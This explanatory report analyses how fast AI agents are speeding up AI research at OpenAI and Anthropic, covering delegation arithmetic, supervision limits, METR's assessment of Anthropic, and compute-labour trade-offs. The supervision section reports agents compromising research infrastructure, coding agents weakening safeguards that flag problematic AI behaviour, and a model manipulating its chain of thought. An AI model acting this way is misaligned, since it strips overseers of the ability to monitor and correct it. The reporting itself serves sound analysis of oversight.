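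OpenAI's 25% success rate on complex inference coding tasks counts only successes without help, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, counted all of that 75% as failures. Help made a large difference on longer tasks. If more than half of all successes involved an intervention, the total success rate must have been more than double the unassisted rate. For example, if the unassisted rate was 25%, agents and people together completed over 50% of the tasks.

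### Which tasks the success rates cover

As The Rundown AI notes, OpenAI's September charts exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the classifier labels 40 of 100 tasks as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks may well have succeeded less often than the rest, because a result that nobody used leaves little evidence of success.

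A larger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. Such a change alone can raise the success rate a great deal. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of what researchers delegate, the overall rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to three-fifths, the rate rises to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August.

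Selection can also hide progress. As researchers come to trust agents, they may delegate harder problems that would still take a person three hours, which would hold down the success rate. OpenAI's figures can't separate the two effects.

The 46% also doesn't measure the work that researchers keep for themselves. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research, high-level planning was a minimal share. This is partly because planning produces few words. A decision to drop one form of sparse attention might take a paragraph, while the code to test another takes thousands of lines. Even an agent that made every major decision would probably produce mostly code. But OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system, so the small share also seems to reflect who makes the decisions.

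### When delegating saves time

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Let *H* be the time a person would need to do the task, *p* the agent's chance of success, and *c* the time the person needs to specify the task and check the result. The person spends *c* in every case. If the agent fails, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the person also has to do the task, which takes *H*. The expected time is therefore

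$$T = c + (1-p)H$$

Delegating saves time when *T* is less than *H*, which means when

$$c < pH$$

For a three-hour task with a success rate of 46% and half an hour for instructions and checking, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours. The task speedup is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. The next table applies the formula to OpenAI's success rates, using the midpoint of each time range. The last two rows assume the task would take a person three hours.

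| Task | *H* | *p* | Expected time if *c* is 30 minutes | Delegating pays if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours, March | 3 hours | 23% | 2.81 hours | 41 minutes |
| 2–4 hours, October | 3 hours | 46% | 2.12 hours | 83 minutes |
| 4–8 hours, March | 6 hours | 13% | 5.72 hours | 47 minutes |
| 4–8 hours, October | 6 hours | 35% | 4.40 hours | 126 minutes |
| Monitoring a training run | 3 hours | 79% | 1.13 hours | 142 minutes |
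| Writing inference code | 3 hours | 25% | 2.75 hours | 45 minutes |

Delegating a three-hour task saved about 11 minutes on average in March and 53 minutes in October. The success rate had only doubled, but the saving grew almost fivefold because the half hour of overhead stayed the same. This may be one reason agent use grew so much faster than success rates. Half an hour is probably too little for longer tasks, though, since there is more work to check.

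The formula can underestimate the benefit in two ways. It assumes that the person starts over after a failure, whereas at OpenAI people often step in and rescue the work. If another half hour of help saves half of the failed three-hour tasks, the expected time falls from 2.12 hours to about 1.6. The formula also assumes that every failed task still has to be done, but a researcher with a long list of optional experiments can drop the ones that fail. If each task takes half an hour to specify and check, the researcher can delegate 16 in an eight-hour day and expect about seven to succeed, compared with fewer than three when working alone.

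On the other hand, the formula assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose the person misses a share *m* of the failures, and each one costs *K* hours to put right later. Then

$$T = c + (1-p)\left[(1-m)H + mK\right]$$

If the person misses one failure in ten and each missed failure wastes 20 hours, the expected time for the October task is 0.5 + 0.54 × (2.7 + 2), or about 3.04 hours, which is slightly longer than doing the work by hand. Losing 20 hours is realistic when other work depends on the result. For example, The AI Scientist's overlapping test set could have led to misleading results in every later experiment that relied on it.

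Errors spread this way in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics. The company released a large set of results on 6 October. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Running more agents in parallel saves more time only while people can keep up with them. If each hour of an agent's work needs *a* minutes of human attention, one person can direct at most

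$$N = \frac{60}{a}$$

agents at once. At ten minutes per agent-hour, the limit is six, and that leaves the person no time for anything else. Someone who wants to keep half the day free can direct only three.

OpenAI's researchers may already be close to this limit. An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 agent-hours a day. If each agent-hour took ten minutes to supervise, supervision would take 7.6 hours, almost the whole working day. If researchers spend half the day on supervision, they have a little over five minutes for each agent-hour.

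One person can direct fewer agents at once if the agents are faster. If a task takes an agent three hours and a person spends half an hour on instructions and checking, the agent needs ten minutes of the person's time per hour. The person can then direct six agents. If a better agent finishes the same task in one hour, it needs 30 minutes of the person's time in that hour, so the person can direct only two. Those two agents finish as many tasks as the six slower ones. To get more done, the company has to reduce the human time per task.

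A researcher can put one agent in charge of others, called "subagents", and read a single report instead of one from each agent. But the coordinating agent decides what goes into the report, so the researcher may never learn about a subagent's mistake. OpenAI includes subagents in its figures for agents running at once, so some researchers with a peak of four or more may have given instructions to only one.

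Supervision also has to catch agents doing things they shouldn't. OpenAI paused some training in July 2026 after agents compromised its research infrastructure. In October it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Someone who only skims the finished code might easily miss a change like that.

Automatic monitoring can do some of the checking, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that it will keep up. Companies often monitor a model through its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki wrote in September that this was becoming less reliable. GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its own chain of thought, and models can now complete some multi-step tasks without writing one. Pachocki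 therefore expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general. In the delegation formula, less reliable monitoring means either a larger *c*, because people have to check more themselves, or a larger *m*, because they miss more.

OpenAI staff's contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the July incident, and treats the measure as only a rough guide to where people spend their time.

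### What researchers say about the agents

The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", a common name for careless machine-made work. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said Codex had helped to produce key insights about the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These recollections cover only a few ideas, and it is hard to say who deserves credit for an insight that emerged from a long exchange with an agent. Still, the interviews suggest that agents have begun to contribute to the Design phase as well as to coding.

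OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. The headcount answer suggests that a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents multiply it by roughly 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

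That is too high if output also depends on compute. Suppose output is headcount to the power α times compute to the power 1 − α. If losing 40% of the people hurts as much as losing 30% of the compute, then

$$0.6^{\alpha} = 0.7^{1-\alpha}$$

which gives α ≈ 0.41. The agents then multiply the team's output by 1/0.6^0.41, or about 1.23. The same survey answers therefore imply a gain of anywhere from 23% to 67%, depending on how much compute matters. The question was hypothetical, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, so neither figure is reliable. Still, even the higher one is tiny compared with the elevenfold growth in running time.

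### Agent use and research output

The other signs of faster research are harder to interpret. OpenAI says its researchers are contributing code faster. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, having risen along with Codex use. But OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over that period, and more compute would allow more experiments even without agents. The increase could also mean that researchers are choosing experiments less carefully.

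Technical support has changed more visibly. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they aren't asking them in another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers who needed help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one team has stopped holding them. A researcher who used to wait until the next day for help with a broken experiment may now get an answer in minutes, and the people who used to answer those questions can do other work.

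OpenAI's November report treats agent use as an input to research, and counts code, experiments and a capability index called OpenAI ECI as outputs. The index comes closest to measuring progress, because code and experiments matter only if they lead to better models. But the index also rises when the company trains with more compute or when people have good ideas, so attributing an increase to agents requires an estimate of what would have happened without them.

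Outside estimates of the effect on people's work are modest. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, including planning software and meeting other engineers as well as writing code, at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times later. If engineering makes up half of research and the rest goes no faster, a 1.6 times speedup in engineering would make research 1.23 times faster overall, by Amdahl's formula. These estimates predate the rapid growth in agent use in the autumn, so the speedup may now be higher. The closest independent measurement of progress in the models themselves is METR's at Anthropic, which found that benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate.

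## How much faster AI development has become at Anthropic

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, according to METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's data. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, which would put the progress multiplier at Anthropic close to two. But the figure depends heavily on how analysts draw the trend, and Anthropic has kept much of the evidence secret.

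### How to estimate a progress multiplier

Growth in agent hours or lines of code, such as OpenAI has reported, doesn't measure how much better the models are getting. It is more direct to track the models' capabilities and check whether the pace of improvement has changed. Models from different years have taken different tests, so comparing them requires a common scale.

Epoch AI's scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale, as the reference note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In a simple version of the method, a model with capability *C* should get the following score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

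$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(C-D)}}$$

Here *k* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on that benchmark. Once analysts have estimated each benchmark's difficulty, they can place a new model on the scale even if it has taken only some of the tests.

Anthropic adapted this into its own index, which METR calls AECI. According to the companion note *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few benchmarks connect the internal and public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

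The next step is to fit a line that can bend at some date *T*:

$$y = a + bt + d\,\max(0,\ t - T)$$

The index *y* rises by *b* points a year before *T* and by *b* + *d* points a year afterwards, so progress has sped up by a factor of (*b* + *d*)/*b*. The recent trend in METR's graph of AECI is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the index used to rise by about 15 points a year.

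A company's progress can appear to speed up just because it releases models more often, since each improvement then shows up sooner on a graph of scores. In one test for acceleration, Epoch AI avoids this by drawing a straight line between successive record scores instead of keeping the score flat until the next record.

The ratio of the slopes reflects every cause of the change. Steady growth in compute doesn't affect it, because that growth contributes to both slopes. Faster growth in compute, a hiring spree, or a new training technique would raise the ratio. An analyst has to estimate how much each contributed before crediting AI with the rest.

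### What METR found

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees.

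METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it did see their scores. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could place such a model on the timeline by using the date when most employees got access to it. These models made a difference. With them, the estimated acceleration rose to 1.9 from the 1.7 or so in an earlier Anthropic system card, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

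| Calculation | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

In its overall judgement, METR compares the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, whereas 1.1 times would have added only about five weeks of progress. The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty, since other defensible ways of analysing the data give results well below its lower limit of 1.5.

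METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case a trend that includes the other companies' models is a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The public evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

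All these figures apply to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track wider abilities. Agents have done much better at research with a score to improve than on open questions, so scores on well-specified tasks could start rising twice as fast while research judgement improves more slowly.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That includes some models that advanced the frontier, which fits METR's conclusion.

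Other causes are harder to rule out. METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. By October 2026 it thought AI accounted for most of the increase, and its staff's subjective guess was about 80%. If the causes simply add up, and progress is twice as fast as before, AI's contribution on its own makes progress

$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8$$

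times as fast. With the measured 1.9 in place of 2, the answer is about 1.7. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, it is 1.5. These multipliers use the earlier rate as a baseline, and AI was already giving researchers some help then, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a somewhat higher figure.

Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. According to Brinsa, another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

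In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, since people voted with emoji and the question was about their own speed. Another reason for doubt is that developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

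AI still contributes mainly by helping people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a twofold speedup is enough to reject the strictest theories of how compute limits research, but compute could still become a limit later.

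### What Anthropic kept secret

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it was protecting confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see that AECI rose faster, but they cannot check METR's main reasons for attributing most of the rise to AI, or its reasons for expecting no serious bottleneck in the coming year. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

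A second team with access to the same hidden evidence might reach a different estimate. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to combine it.

METR has some independence from Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free model use. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

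Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on that question, so the assessment can't show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of its models, uses a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an early warning. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused the speed-up, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

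In an August 2026 risk report covering February to July, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster but hadn't doubled its pace, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models were reaching the top scores on its best tests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

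The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

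METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticized the previous risk report, from February, more broadly, saying it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

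Anthropic's position then moved closer to METR's. By early November, the company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment or see its unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra reasons that METR found progress going about twice as fast, ruled out faster growth in training compute, and credited AI with most of the change.

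That is a reasonable reading of the policy, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause. If AI's own contribution had to double the pace, METR's central figures of about 1.8 would fall just short. The policy also uses a different baseline from METR's. It compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR used the average rate over nineteen months. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace than that average during some of that time, the multiplier under the policy is lower.

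### What a doubling would mean for researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace, Cotra argues, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than that. The argument starts with effective compute, a measure that combines the compute used in training with the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a share *s* of normal progress comes from better methods, and the rest from growth in training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

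$$\frac{2 - (1 - s)}{s} = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

This is 2.5 if methods normally account for two-thirds of progress, and 3 if they account for half. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of researchers' labour times the square root of the compute for experiments. With the same compute, improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the labour needed to perhaps 10 times as much, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside the company.

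Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold speedup in the Slack polls. It is much higher than Kwa's July estimate, based on the growth in Anthropic's code, that researchers were producing about 2.5 times as much. In Cotra's model, 2.5 times as much labour would make methods improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Kwa used second-quarter data, and AI may have become far more helpful by October. It is also possible that other causes explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks, or that research depends less on compute than the square root implies.

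### A one-off jump or a late start

METR's choice of October 2025 as the break is open to question. The simplest alternative is that Anthropic's models jumped once and then kept improving at nearly their old pace. If the index normally rises by 15 points a year and a new kind of model adds 14 points at once, the index rises by 29 points that year. A line drawn through that year would make progress look about twice as fast, but the index would rise by only 15 points the next year.

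The likely candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos, which began a new line of larger models in 2026. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could support a case for a jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Dprkay agrees that a jump can't explain everything. In a redrawn version of METR's graph that leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is a substantial acceleration but well short of a doubling.

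Another objection is that Anthropic's pace might have doubled because of large-scale reasoning training, which it adopted later than OpenAI. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, attributes that acceleration to OpenAI's models and says that Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once.

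METR's account partly supports this objection, since METR says other factors played a large role in late 2025. But it claims that by October 2026 AI had become the main reason for the faster pace. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this claim, so outsiders can't rule out the objection.

OpenAI's record provides a partial check. If AI help doubles the pace of research, OpenAI should eventually speed up a second time, but nostalgebraist finds that its public scores have risen in a roughly straight line since 2024. This is weak evidence against a doubling, because agent use at OpenAI took off only in mid-2026 and public scores leave out unreleased models. Future data should help separate the possible causes of Anthropic's speedup. If AI help is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models improve, whereas a late switch to reasoning training gives no particular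 reason to expect further acceleration.

Training models on more tasks like those in a company's benchmarks could also inflate the trend, because it raises the company's index without necessarily making the models better at research. Outsiders can't easily check for this in AECI because most of its tests are internal.

Many of those tests are also becoming too easy. In the formula for benchmark scores, a model with *k*(*C* − *D*) equal to 3 scores 95%, and one with 5 scores 99%. The second model is far more capable, but a few badly written questions could hide the difference. The estimate for the newest models then depends on the hard benchmarks that remain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) notes that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models as well.

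### What forecasters expected

An acceleration of this size came sooner than many forecasters expected. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events of all kinds. Respondents estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier rate.

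The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When told to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the groups gave closer medians of 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought an acceleration was most likely to come from post-training and unlikely to come from physical compute. METR's finding about training compute at Anthropic is consistent with the prediction about physical compute.

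METR's twofold estimate doesn't settle the survey question, which is about a threefold acceleration sustained for two years across the whole field. The estimate and the survey question also use different baselines. Epoch AI's index was already rising 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. If progress across all developers has since become another 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's broader calculation, the combined increase is about 2.7 times. But the two calculations use different versions of the index, and neither measures effective compute directly, so this only suggests that a threefold acceleration is less remote than it looked in 2025.

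Some more recent forecasts were also too low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one.

### Better ways to measure progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why loss alone wouldn't be enough.

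Loss has an advantage over benchmarks, because a model can't reach the top score and stop providing information. But it leaves out everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's examples, in which lower loss is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
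| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 has the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher, which is about a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. If the late-2025 acceleration came from reinforcement learning, a chart of pretraining loss would not show it.

Kaplan also warns that companies could shift the numbers by changing how they train or evaluate a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the curves fall but not the values. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

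The last of these is the hardest to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and recommends using them together. Several would help separate the causes that METR had to weigh largely by judgement. Regular figures on research headcount would show whether hiring could explain a change in pace. A breakdown of compute by use would show whether researchers had more capacity for experiments. It would also show the split between safety and other work, which METR could not check at Anthropic.

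Another proposed metric is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. A rise might mean that AI was replacing human labour, but a company could also raise the share by buying more chips. Randomised trials give the best evidence of what AI itself adds, but they are expensive, and METR has had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI. Even a perfect trial would measure only the speedup on particular tasks, not how much faster the models improve as a result.

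Companies are unlikely to publish all of these figures, since some would help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive ones, including how companies use their compute and how often they let AI make high-stakes decisions. Governments could then publish totals for the whole industry. But these totals would hide differences between companies. For example, METR's estimate for Anthropic alone was considerably higher than its estimate for all developers together.

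## Compute limits, parallel work and feedback

If agents could do all the thinking in AI research, from choosing questions to interpreting results, a company could expand its research workforce by running more copies of its models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the compute needed to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The copies might be slow. If each took thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Even so, the workforce could grow far faster than the company's supply of chips. Researchers disagree about how much faster AI would then improve.

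### How well labour can replace compute

Let *L* be research labour, whether people or agents supply it, and let *K* be the compute available for experiments. Economists often describe the output of two such inputs with the formula

$$Y = \left(aL^{q} + (1-a)K^{q}\right)^{1/q}$$

Here *a* is the weight on labour, and *q* determines how easily one input can replace the other. Take *a* = 0.5 and *q* = −1, and let the company start with one unit of each input, so that *Y* = 1. If labour grows tenfold and compute stays the same, output is

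$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/10 + 0.5/1} = \frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.82$$

With unlimited labour the first term vanishes, and output is 1/0.5 = 2. As in Amdahl's law, the part that hasn't grown limits total output.

The answer depends heavily on *q*. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *q*), which is higher when the inputs replace each other more easily. In the table, *a* is fixed at 0.5 and *K* at 1.

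| σ | *q* | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, adding agents cannot raise output past the ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square-root rule that Cotra applied to Anthropic, and output grows without limit, though much more slowly than labour. The ceiling also depends on the weight. With *q* = −1 and *a* = 0.8, it is 5 instead of 2.

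### An attempt to measure it

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per researcher. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. With *w* for the cost of a researcher and *p* for the price of compute, σ is the slope in

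$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

The slope was 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher. Labour and compute would then be easy to substitute for each other, and a very large number of agents could speed up research enormously.

Because researchers may learn little about a huge model from testing a tiny one, Whitfill and Wu also tried defining *K* as the number of experiments near the size of its leading models that a company could run. They calculated this by dividing the company's research compute by the compute used to train those models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the formula, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

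The two versions disagree because compute became far cheaper over the decade, while models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Meanwhile, wages shrank as a share of research spending. If *K* is raw compute, companies shifted their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. If *K* is the number of near-frontier experiments, they spent more and more on the input whose price was rising, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

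The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain, because calculating compute prices differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. Both estimates also describe how companies combined compute with human researchers, and agents may use compute differently.

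### Why a thousand agents are not a thousand times as fast

We have so far counted a thousand agents as a thousand units of labour, which overstates their contribution because some research has to happen in order. Suppose a new training method needs five rounds of testing, and each round is a two-day run whose result determines the next. The work takes ten days whether the company has ten agents or ten thousand. With more chips, the agents could test many versions at once in each round, but only shorter runs or faster chips would reduce the total time.

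Agents also duplicate one another's work. If there are 100 equally promising ideas and each agent picks one at random, ten agents will try between nine and ten different ideas on average, 100 agents will try 63, and 1,000 will try nearly all of them, so the last 900 agents add only 37 ideas. Copies of one model may do worse because they tend to pick the same ideas, as in Anthropic's first alignment study.

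Someone then has to combine the results of parallel work. Two changes that each speed up training may cancel out when used together. Twenty improvements make 190 pairs, and testing even a fraction of them takes compute. A larger workforce can therefore make the chip shortage worse by producing more improvements to test together.

Growth models usually allow for duplicated work by making the pace of progress proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power below 1. At a power of one half, a thousand agents make research about 32 times as fast as one agent. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that under this assumption, enough researchers could still make research go at any speed. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.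 Trammell argues that a project can absorb only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and that the limit depends on "parallelization technology", the means of dividing up work, coordinating it and recombining the results. Examples would include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once and Anthropic's software for running teams of agents.

Agents should start with a higher limit than people, because a new copy needs no training or introductions and can read every other agent's code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, after which the limit would have to keep rising for progress to keep accelerating. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the limit makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than the technology itself, AI progress can still accelerate without end, but more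 gradually. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make progress faster but won't make it keep accelerating.

Hardly anyone has studied how quickly this limit rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up nanoGPT training, for a fixed time and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far that point can move.

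### How better AI feeds back into research

If agents discover a more efficient algorithm, the same chips can run more agents, which may find the next improvement sooner. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

Eth and Davidson illustrate these two opposing effects with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the work needed for each doubling grows by a larger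 factor than the workforce, which doubles each time.

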